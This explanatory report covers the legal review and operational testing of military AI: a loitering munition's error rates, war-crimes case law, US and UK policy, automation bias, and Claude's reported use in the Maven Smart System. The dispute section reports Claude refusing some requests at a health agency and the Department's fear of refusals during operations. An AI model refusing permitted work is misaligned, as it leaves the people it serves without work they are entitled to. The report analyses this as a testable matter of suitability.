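A weapons review is an assessment of whether the law would prohibit a weapon in its expected use. Some treaties ban a type of weapon outright. If no such ban applies, the reviewer considers whether the weapon would cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, whether its user can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires, and whether it would do severe, lasting and widespread damage to the environment. The reviewer need not consider every possible misuse, since any rifle can be used to attack civilians.

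Whether a particular attack is lawful is a separate question that depends on the facts at the time. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

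For a rifle, the two inquiries are separate because the reviewer examines the bullet and barrel and leaves distinction to the soldier. Autonomy brings them closer together because, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. What the loitering munition strikes depends partly on the engineers, who choose the target classes and the score at which the marker selects a vehicle, and partly on the operator, who chooses the area and flight time. People still bear the legal duties, but they can fulfil them only if they know how the munition will behave after launch. Test data therefore matter more to the review of this munition than to the review of a rifle.

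### From "95% correct" to "lawful"

The argument that the munition is lawful because it identifies targets correctly 95% of the time is short, but it needs at least five premises:

1. The system identified 95% of the vehicles in the test correctly.
2. It will do as well where the army uses it.
3. Any vehicle that it correctly identifies as military is a lawful target.
4. The law tolerates the remaining 5% of errors.
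5. An attack on a lawful target is a lawful attack.

An accurate test figure may still measure the wrong thing. In a town where 2% of vehicles are military, a program that labels every vehicle civilian is correct 98% of the time. The reviewer needs to know both the share of military vehicles that the system selects and the share of civilian vehicles that it selects by mistake. The army's original acceptance test supplied neither. It counted how many vehicles received a box, so a component that covered the whole screen in boxes would have scored 100%. That criterion was tolerable when the boxes went to an analyst, who could dismiss one around a shed, but it is useless for a munition that attacks whatever is in the box.

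The premise about performance in use has the weaknesses of any robustness claim, as well as a further one, which is that war changes how civilians behave. Civilians fleeing a town in pickup trucks, with their belongings under tarpaulins, may look more like a military convoy than any civilian traffic in the test video did.

Correct identification doesn't establish that a vehicle is a lawful target, because legal status depends on facts that a camera may not capture. Under the protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A civilian lorry carrying artillery shells can meet that definition and look the same as one carrying flour. A military ambulance is a military vehicle, but the law protects it. A supplier can't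 solve the problem by labelling its training video "lawful target" and "unlawful target", because the right label for the same picture could change within an hour.

No treaty sets a legally acceptable error rate, and what a given rate means depends heavily on the surroundings. This applies, for example, to a system that selects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly selects 5% of civilian ones.

| Place | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Military vehicles selected | Civilian vehicles selected | Civilian share of selections |
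| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front line after evacuation | 900 | 100 | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Town behind the front | 20 | 980 | 19 | 49 | 72% |

Nothing about the system differs between the two rows. In the town, most of the vehicles it selects are civilian because there are so many more of them to get wrong. If s is the rate for military vehicles, f the rate for civilian ones and p the military share of the traffic, the share of selections that are correct is:

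s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

For 95% of selections in the town to be military, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the system on about 3,000 independent civilian vehicles without one wrong selection. Even then, the law would not grant the army an allowance for the remaining 5% of selections. A commander who has reason to doubt a particular target would still have to do what is feasible to check it.

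The last premise leaves out proportionality and precautions. A tank in an empty field and a tank beside a full apartment block are equally easy to recognise, but the expected harm to civilians is very different. The military advantage of destroying a tank that guards a river crossing may also be great on the morning of an assault and very small once the enemy has withdrawn. A test of identification contains no information about the operation, so it can't show whether waiting ten minutes for a bus to pass would have been feasible.

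Even if all five premises are granted, the conclusion covers only attacks made with the weapon, and a treaty might still ban the weapon itself. For example, a laser designed to blind people permanently is unlawful for parties to the protocol on blinding lasers, however accurate it is. A low test score also does not make a weapon unlawful. A munition that recognises only 40% of enemy warships and never selects anything else may be a poor purchase, but its failures to recognise warships do not harm civilians.

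Supporters of the argument can reply that people also make mistakes, and that a system that made fewer would spare civilians. If a fair trial shows that the munition selects fewer civilian vehicles than the pilots it would replace, that result is relevant to the duty to choose means that reduce harm. But the trial would have to compare whole decisions, including a pilot's decision to hold fire because something looks odd. It would also have to allow for shared errors. If one copy of the munition mistakes a model of tractor for a missile launcher, every other copy probably will too, whereas other pilots may not repeat one pilot's mistake.

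### When measured error makes a use unlawful

On 2 and 3 May 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring more than 200. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Milan Martić, the Croatian Serb leader who ordered the attacks. The trial chamber relied on the rocket's measured performance in its 2007 judgment, *Prosecutor v. Martić*.

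The Orkan was an unguided rocket with a warhead of 288 bomblets, which scattered over about two hectares. At its maximum range of 50 kilometres it could land about 1,000 metres off in any direction, and the crews had fired from roughly that distance. If a rocket were equally likely to land anywhere within that radius, an area of about 314 hectares, its bomblets would cover a given building about once in 157 shots. Real impacts tend to cluster around the aim point, so the odds are somewhat better, but most rockets would still miss the building and hit something else in the city.

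The defence argued that Zagreb contained military targets. The judges considered this irrelevant because the Orkan could not hit specific targets, given its characteristics and the range from which it was fired. They called it an indiscriminate weapon whose use in a densely populated area would cause severe casualties. That Martić knew of these effects also helped persuade them that he had deliberately attacked civilians. In 2008, the appeals chamber upheld his convictions for the shelling.

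The Orkan rocket's dispersion mattered because of where the crews fired it. The same error would have raised a different question if the target had been an armoured column on an empty plain. The loitering munition's wrong selections are the equivalent of that dispersion. An army that knows the figures in the table and still launches over the town would struggle to argue that it was directing its attack at military vehicles, and a commander who received the test report could not easily plead ignorance. Test data can therefore support a finding that a use is unlawful far more directly than a finding that a weapon is lawful.

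A later case shows why such data should not be turned into a general threshold. In *Prosecutor v. Gotovina* (2011), trial judges at the same tribunal treated artillery shells that landed more than 200 metres from an identified military target as evidence of unlawful attacks on Croatian towns. The appeals chamber rejected this standard in 2012 because the trial judges had not explained how they derived 200 metres from the evidence, and acquitted the two generals. How far a shell strays depends on the gun, the range and the wind. A reviewer setting a limit on the munition's errors would need to derive it from evidence about that munition and its surroundings.

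### What a reviewer needs from testers

Reviewers usually depend on evidence others have gathered, often for another purpose. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states tell suppliers what error rates, confidence thresholds and test documents they expect. For the munition, the request to the test team might look like this.

| Legal issue | What testers can measure | What remains for others to judge |
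| --- | --- | --- |
| Directing the weapon at a target | Wrong selections and distance from the aim point, for each condition | Whether the target is a military objective that day |
| Protected people and objects | Selections of ambulances, civilian lorries and vehicles showing a white flag | Who is in or near the vehicle |
| Limiting the effects | Area of damage, and how far and how long the munition can fly | Whether the expected harm would be excessive |
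| Precautions | Time left to abort, share of abort commands that work, behaviour when the radio link fails | Whether the commander took every feasible step |
| Unnecessary suffering | Fragments, blast and likely wounds | Whether the military purpose justifies the injury |

A reviewer needs the sample size behind each figure. If testers show the system 299 independent ambulances and it selects none, they can be 95% confident that it would select fewer than about 1% of ambulances like those. If the munitions then encounter 500 ambulances during a campaign, the test result is compatible with up to about five strikes on them. The reviewer also needs the selection threshold. A threshold of 0.3 may suit an analyst who wants to see every possible vehicle, but it would be hard to defend for a weapon, because the law requires people to treat someone as a civilian in case of doubt.

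The lawyer, in turn, has to tell the testers early which protected objects to include in the trials. Testers who work only from the military requirement will film tanks and may finish without filming an ambulance.

### Conditions of use and new reviews

Because Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can find that a weapon's use is lawful only under certain conditions, such as a limited flight time, a boundary that the munition can't cross or an operator's approval of each strike.

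Test data help decide what condition to place on the system's use. If the system wrongly selects one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it inspects, it would make one wrong selection every 200 flight hours over a desert track where it inspects five an hour, but two every hour over a town where it inspects 2,000 an hour. Restricting the munition to places with little civilian traffic would prevent far more of these errors than another year of work on the model. The unit must be able to check that the condition is met, which rules out "use only where no civilians are present".

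A change to the weapon or its expected use calls for a new review if it could alter the earlier legal conclusion. Connecting the vehicle marker to a munition plainly calls for one, as does adding a class of target, moving from desert to towns, or removing the operator's approval. Retraining is harder to classify because the system's purpose stays the same but its errors may change. A model that finds more tanks after retraining may also mistake more tractors for tanks. The reviewer can prepare for this by naming the measurements the legal finding depends on, so that engineers know which results must go back to a lawyer. A state's legal position can also change. Many states have joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons like the Orkan with its bomblets, so even a perfectly accurate version would now fail their reviews.

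The American counter-drone memorandum applies a similar idea to safety. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. They must also share completed legal reviews. Sharing them makes sense among services that answer to the same law, if the configuration record shows that two units have the same weapon.

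### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The United States adds a policy process to its legal review, set out in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The directive dates from 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as its latest update. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement appears to be public yet, so the 2023 text seems to be still in force. Anyone who cites it should first check the department's list of directives.

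The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The loitering munition would fit this definition. If an operator chose each target and the munition only flew to it, the system would be semi-autonomous and subject to lighter rules. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. Whether operators can exercise that judgment depends partly on performance, which trials with real crews have to establish.

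The directive calls for thorough verification of hardware and software and for realistic testing against an adversary who adapts. Senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into an exempt category, such as certain operator-supervised defences of bases and ships. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

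The pending update may change who must go through this process. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that officials and commentators routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and that the update should tighten the definitions. CSIS proposes a larger change, treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

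### Systems that advise but do not fire

If the army abandons the munition but keeps the vehicle marker for its analysts, it still has to decide whether the marker needs a weapons review. Article 36 doesn't define "means or method of warfare", and states differ on whether the phrase covers decision-support systems.

On a narrow reading of the review requirement, software that highlights vehicles doesn't need a review because it doesn't itself injure anyone. An analyst and a commander are involved between the software's output and any strike, and they remain responsible for distinction, proportionality and precautions. If the software needed a review, binoculars and maps might too. The American counter-drone memorandum is close to this view, since it exempts systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive review.

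On a broader reading, a system that nominates targets helps to determine whom a force attacks. If a commander has 20 seconds to approve each nomination and sees only the cropped image, the commander will probably fail to catch most of the system's errors, and the arrangement then differs little from an autonomous weapon. Some states therefore extend their reviews to equipment that contributes directly to targeting.

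The recent UN text might widen the duty to review weapons under Article 36 without anyone having clearly intended it. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), described such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The final text of September 2026 refers instead to a combination "operating together". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that parts of a network can operate together much more loosely, with one sensor finding a target today and another tomorrow. Read literally, the new wording could make sensors and analysis software part of a weapon system, and so subject to review, merely because they can supply data to one. The group's chair maintained that the new phrase means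 the same as the old one.

An army can act sensibly without settling the treaty's meaning. The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. It calls for appropriate steps such as legal reviews for military AI capabilities generally, including decision support. For the vehicle marker, a lawyer could ask what would happen in an attack if a box were wrong, and whether anyone would have the time and information to notice. If the boxes only help analysts count traffic, a short note explaining why no weapons review is needed may be enough. If they go straight into a list of targets, the army would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading of the treaty.

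### The UN talks and the case for new rules

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In early September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that can't comply.

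In the last days of the talks, negotiators removed much of the text that would have mattered to testers. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the talks, Armenia's delegate welcomed that the draft still contained legal reviews and safeguards on reliability and bias. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. By the chair's account, the final version still requires that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of such a weapon in different circumstances. It is hard to see how anyone could meet that requirement without test data.

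For now, accepting authorities have no new international rule to apply. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that seven states, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiations. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

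Russia holds that existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate argued that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that such weapons could reduce harm. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. The Martić case partly supports Russia's position, since the judges needed no special rule about the Orkan to conclude that firing it at Zagreb was a crime. General rules also cover weapons that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a technical definition may be out of date before enough states have ratified it.

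Austria's delegate replied at the same meeting that states need legal clarity and that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding instrument that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Supporters of new rules can cite the Orkan too, since the court acted only after seven people had died. Many states later decided that banning cluster munitions was safer than judging each attack afterwards. Weapons reviews happen earlier, but mostly in private, and two states could reach opposite conclusions from the same rate of wrong selections without having to explain their reasoning.

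Both sides agree that existing law applies to these weapons, so a review of the loitering munition can't wait for the talks to end. The strongest case for new rules concerns how much evidence a state must have before it fields a weapon that selects its own targets, because existing law is least specific on that question. The September elements would do little to fix this unless negotiators restore something like the lost provisions on reliability and predictability.

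## Judging whether the system suits the mission

Suppose the army gives up the munition and issues the vehicle marker to its analysts, as it first intended. The marker has passed its test, its limits are on record and the lawyers have no objection. The accepting authority still has to judge whether the unit will do its job better with the marker than without it.

### Effectiveness and suitability

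American rules split this judgment in two. In DoD Instruction 5000.98, the US Department of Defense defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions in contested conditions. Because the definition concerns the unit, a marker that finds every vehicle isn't effective if the analysts' reports get no better. Operational suitability is the degree to which a force can put a system into field use and sustain it there satisfactorily. The instruction lists about fifteen considerations, including these:

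| Consideration | Question for the vehicle marker |
| --- | --- |
| Availability | Do the laptops keep running through a 12-hour shift in the heat? |
| Interoperability | Can an analyst send a vehicle's position to the headquarters map without retyping it? |
| Human system interface | Does the box cover the detail that the analyst needs to see? |
| Manpower | Does the unit need another person to deal with the alerts? |
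| Maintainability | Can the unit reinstall the software without the supplier's engineer? |
| Training | How long does a new analyst take to use it competently? |

A convoy-marking system that finds convoys in time may be effective but unsuitable if it needs a supplier's engineer every morning. If it runs for months without attention but covers only roads that nobody needs to watch, it is suitable but ineffective.

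In British policy, paragraph 169 of the MOD's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) makes a related distinction between verification, which demonstrates that an AI system meets its requirements, and validation, which demonstrates that it meets the user's needs. Testing against the army's 90% criterion is verification, while validation has to start from what the analysts are meant to achieve.

### Working back from the mission

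Suppose the analysts' main task is to give the commander of a river crossing at least 20 minutes' warning before an enemy convoy arrives. The mission outcome is a timely warning, which depends on four steps. The test team estimates how often each step succeeds when the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| A drone films the convoy | 80% |
| The marker draws a box | 97% |
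| The analyst confirms the vehicles | 85% |
| The report reaches the commander in time | 70% |

The chance of a timely warning is 0.80 × 0.97 × 0.85 × 0.70, or about 46%. The marker easily meets its specification, yet the commander gets no timely warning of more than half the convoys. Improving the marker's rate to 99% would raise the chance only to 47%. If the unit cut late reports from 30% to 10%, perhaps by letting analysts send warnings without an officer's signature, the chance would rise to 59%.

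The mission can also require less than the specification. The marker found only 60% of vehicles in dust or at dusk, but a commander may need to know only that a convoy is coming. If the marker had an independent 60% chance of detecting each of ten trucks, it would almost certainly find at least one. But one dust cloud may hide all ten, so the chance of detecting the convoy is somewhere between 60% and 100%, and the army would have to measure it on whole convoys. The MOD accepts this kind of reasoning in paragraph 207, because some systems can tolerate wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable.

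A test team can't draw up such a chain without people who know the work. If reports wait an hour for a signature, for example, the person who knows this is probably a sergeant who has never seen the contract. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and recommends that programme offices, testers and operators keep revising the measures together.

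### When vehicles are rare

The acceptance criterion counts only the vehicles that the marker finds, but an analyst also has to deal with alerts on images that contain no vehicle. Suppose the marker raises an alert on 97% of images with a vehicle and 2% of images without one. If half of the test images contain a vehicle, nearly every alert is right. On a quiet stretch of road, where perhaps one image in 200 contains a vehicle, about four in five alerts would be false.

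| | Test set | Quiet road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Images with a vehicle | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 9,700 | 97 |
| False alerts | 200 | 398 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 98% | 20% |

As with the munition over the town, the error rates haven't changed, but the share of alerts that are correct falls because vehicles are much rarer. US Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 calls this share precision and requires test strategies to include it. A precision figure can't be interpreted without the proportion of vehicles in the test set, so the authority should ask for both.

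To make 90% of alerts correct on the quiet road, the supplier would have to cut false alerts from 2% of empty images to about 0.05%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 5,500 independent empty images with no false alerts. Raising the marker's alert threshold is quicker, but it misses more vehicles. If a higher threshold gave 90% detection and 0.2% false alerts, the analyst would see 90 correct alerts and 40 false ones.

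A marker with 20% precision can still be useful. If the unit collects 20,000 images a day, an analyst who spends two seconds on each needs about 11 hours to look at them all. Checking 495 alerts at 20 seconds each takes two and three-quarter hours, including more than two hours on false alerts. The checking may take less time in practice, since one shed can cause fifty alerts in a row and the analyst will recognise it after the first few.

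The larger danger is that the analyst stops checking alerts carefully. Someone who has just dismissed 20 false alerts about sheds may well dismiss a correct one about a truck. If unaided analysts find 67 of the 100 vehicles, an analyst with the marker must confirm at least 67 of the 97 correct alerts (69%) to do as well.

### How people respond to automated advice

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton studied this effect with simple alarms in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). They interrupted people doing a demanding task with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were genuine. Analysts should do better because they can inspect the picture behind each alert, though perhaps not when they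 are tired at the end of a night shift.

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) pooled results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids. When an aid's reliability was below about 70%, people tended to perform worse with it than without any aid. That threshold is an average over laboratory tasks, so it would be a mistake to write it into a contract, but the finding gives reason to doubt that an imperfect aid is always better than none.

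People also rely too much on aids that are usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that prompted them about events. When the computer failed to prompt them, these students responded correctly to about 59% of events, compared with 97% for students who had worked without it. When it gave advice that the other gauges showed was wrong, students followed it about two times in three. Because the participants were not trained crews, the percentages won't transfer to an army unit.

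In a more recent experiment using a military task, Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance was greatest among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew more. A short familiarisation course might therefore make analysts trust the marker more than they should, which is a reason to test them after the training they will receive.

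On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. The board also thought that if the operators had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

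### Testing the human in the loop

Project teams often answer doubts about an AI system by saying that a human makes the final decision. This safeguard depends on how well that person performs in the particular job, so the authority should ask for evidence of their performance, as it would for any other component. The evidence has to show that the person can notice an error, has the time and information to check it, and is free to overrule the system.

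The design of the work may prevent analysts from finding vehicles the system missed. An analyst who sees only the images the system has marked can reject a false alert but can't find a missed vehicle, because no one sees that image. An analyst who sees the full video could catch some missed vehicles, but would save much less time.

Ordinary trials contain too few of the rarer errors to measure how often analysts catch them. On the quiet road, one day of video gives the analyst 398 false alerts to reject but only three missed vehicles to notice. Testers can plant more missed vehicles by removing the boxes the system draws around some of them. If they remove 50 boxes over two weeks and the analysts notice ten of those vehicles, the analysts' review catches about a fifth of such errors. Testers should spread the planted errors thinly, since analysts who meet one every few minutes will become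 unusually alert.

US Department of Defense (DoD) Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to evaluate much of this. Its list of what to evaluate includes the user's ability to predict and interpret what the system does, even when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and to recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm to the mission. The list's entry on workload concerns how much work the system can handle, so a test team that follows it literally could forget to measure the analyst's workload. Another paragraph of the manual does mention cognitive and physiological assessments of operators.

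American operational tests must use typical military users. The British MOD defines users more broadly, including maintainers, support staff and people whom the system affects. It requires projects to write acceptance criteria for human factors and to involve users again after a model is retrained. Training must also cover edge cases that force a team back to its older way of working. The army could switch off the marker halfway through an exercise to see whether the analysts can cope without it.

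Where AI supports important or risky decisions, the ministry adds that a relevant expert should check the output. That check needs its own test.

### Comparing with the present way of working

The army needs a baseline to decide whether any of these results is good enough. The MOD's JSP 936 (paragraph 208) lets a project argue that AI brings no more risk than what it replaces, and gives the example of route planning that people used to do. This argument needs evidence about the old method, and many units have never measured how well theirs works.

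A fair trial compares the same analysts' work with and without the marker. Twelve analysts could each work through one day's video with the marker and another day's without it. Half would start with the marker and half without, and the testers would swap the two days' video between the groups, so that neither fatigue nor an easy day favours one method. The testers would count the vehicles reported, the false reports and the hours spent.

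Suppose the analysts find 67 vehicles in 11 hours on their own and 82 in three hours with the marker, but send five more false reports when they use it. Whether the marker is an improvement depends on what happens after a false report. The unit can probably accept the extra reports if they send a second drone to look, but saving eight hours may not be worth the risk if they send a patrol down a mined road.

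Many published comparisons don't measure how people and software perform together. The Pentagon's 2024 figures for Maven, for example, compare the software alone with analysts alone, so a commander can't use them to judge how well analysts perform with Maven's help. Analysts might do better with it if the software draws their attention to objects they would have overlooked, or worse if they accept its mistakes.

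Two methods can also miss the same share of vehicles on average but fail in different ways. Unaided analysts might miss a third of the vehicles at random when they are tired, while the assisted team misses a third because it misses every vehicle under a net. An enemy can deliberately exploit only the second weakness. Anyone making an argument under paragraph 208 should therefore compare which vehicles each method misses as well as how many.

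### Language models have no single mission

The authority can judge whether a system suits the mission only if it can name the mission. That is hard with a general-purpose language model, which can summarise reports, translate documents, write software and suggest a plan of attack, and whose users will find tasks that nobody anticipated. A good score on one of these tasks is weak evidence about another. War on the Rocks, an American outlet for defence commentary, cites results from HalluLens, a benchmark for invented answers. Leading models gave false information on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions, and on up to 94% of questions about things that don't exist. Newer models may do much better, but an average score over such different tasks would still not show how well a model performs on any one of them.

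A workable approach is to accept the model for named uses, each with its own measure and its own comparison.

| Use | Error to count | Present method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising patrol reports | Important facts omitted or invented | A duty officer's summary |
| Translating captured documents | Mistakes that change the meaning | Military linguists |
| Drafting convoy routes | Routes that vehicles can't use | Transport planners |
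| Suggesting targets | Wrong suggestions that survive human review | Targeting staff |

If the authority wants 95% confidence that serious errors are rarer than 1%, the zero-failure rule requires 299 cases for each use. For four uses, experts would have to judge about 1,200 cases, and the work would start again with each new model. The Pentagon now wants new models in use within 30 days of release. An authority with little time should probably spend most of it testing target suggestions and accept weaker evidence for summaries that an officer will read anyway.

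Staff can easily move from an accepted use to an untested one by typing a different request. If officers start asking a summarising tool which village to search next, that is a new use and needs a new acceptance decision. The authority can restrict the model to certain tools and users, and have someone review a sample of the requests.

### Claude in the Maven Smart System

The US military has already used a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude, in this way. In an April 2026 order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), federal judges wrote that the Department of Defense began using Claude in 2024 in connection with various military operations. War on the Rocks reports that during the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and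 prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March, AFP (2026) called Claude's role in identifying targets "alleged".

One thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If 50 officers shared that work, each would have three minutes per decision. An exercise with planted errors could test whether three minutes is enough for what an officer has to check.

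These figures measure output. They don't show how many targets the system identified correctly, how many suggestions the staff rejected, or whether the strikes advanced the campaign's aims. Speed may have been valuable in itself, since mobile launchers don't stay in place for long. But a force that judges the system by targets per day will also give a higher rating to a version that produces more wrong targets.

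Sources disagree about how well the Department checked the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department and cloud providers conduct security tests and independent evaluations of each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that mimic real applications and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses, without supervision from Anthropic. War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon relies on suppliers' benchmarks and that no part of it can evaluate generative AI independently on the scale it needs. Both accounts can be true. Testing with realistic prompts can show that a model behaves as expected, but without officers, deadlines and live data it can't show what a targeting staff will do with the answers.

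### The dispute over limits on use

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred its products from defence systems.

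Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was about whether the system suited the mission. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, supported using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but called today's leading AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the Department on making these systems more reliable. In its lawsuit, as quoted by Common Dreams, the company added that it had never tested Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the two uses it barred. Its objection to mass surveillance rested mainly on democratic values and gaps in the law, so better test results wouldn't have removed it.

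The Department argued that the armed forces decide how to fight within the law, and that no supplier may have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael also raised a practical worry, saying that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Claude had also refused some requests at a health agency, and that the Department feared a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The Department has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for the two barred purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that its limits covered only broad areas of use.

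Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found one designation unlawful and retaliatory. The court noted that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and that the health agency had been using the commercial version. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Department can't keep using old versions indefinitely. The dissenting judge thought the law didn't cover a supplier that openly enforces its own restrictions. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation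 Upheld* (November 2026). The Department has told MeriTalk that it no longer uses the company's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

Neither ruling decides whether Claude could do the work. If a supplier says it never tested a use, it has no evidence about that use to offer the accepting authority. The buyer can run its own tests and might reach a different conclusion, but it would have no supplier results to build on. A contract that permits all lawful uses widens what the buyer may do, but it doesn't show what the model does well.

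The Department fears that the model will refuse requests. This is a question of suitability, and testers can measure how often it refuses, for example by giving it a few hundred realistic requests from the work it is meant to support, including some about weapons and casualties. The staff also need to be able to finish the task themselves when the model refuses.

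## Recording residual risks and exceptions

The accepting authority knows that the vehicle marker scored 93.5%, but also that it does badly in dust and at dusk, raises false alerts on quiet roads and has never been tested on netted vehicles. If nobody writes this down, the analysts who take over next year will know only that the marker passed.

The army needs a risk record and an exception record. The risk record lists what could go wrong in use and how much risk remains. The exception record lists departures from what the army required, such as a criterion missed, a test not run or a rule waived. The marker's weak result in dust and dusk is probably its largest risk, but it isn't an exception, because the army set one criterion for all 400 vehicles and the marker met it. If a supplier delivers the manual in the wrong file format, that is an exception, though it endangers no one.

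### What to write about each risk

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the American standard usually cited as MIL-STD-882E, requires each programme to keep a hazard tracking system. For every hazard, the system must record the accident that the hazard could cause, the risk assessments, the safeguards considered and chosen, the evidence that they work, and each decision to accept the risk. Both the supplier and the government must have access to the system.

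A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. "The marker misses vehicles at dusk" is a hazard, and the harm might be that a patrol meets an enemy column on a road that an analyst reported clear. An entry that names only the hazard can't be rated, because the harm depends on how the unit uses the analysts' reports. The standard was written with accidents in mind, and it is arguable whether a death in an ambush is "unintentional" in its sense. The army should record the risk anyway, because its commander will care about the patrol either way.

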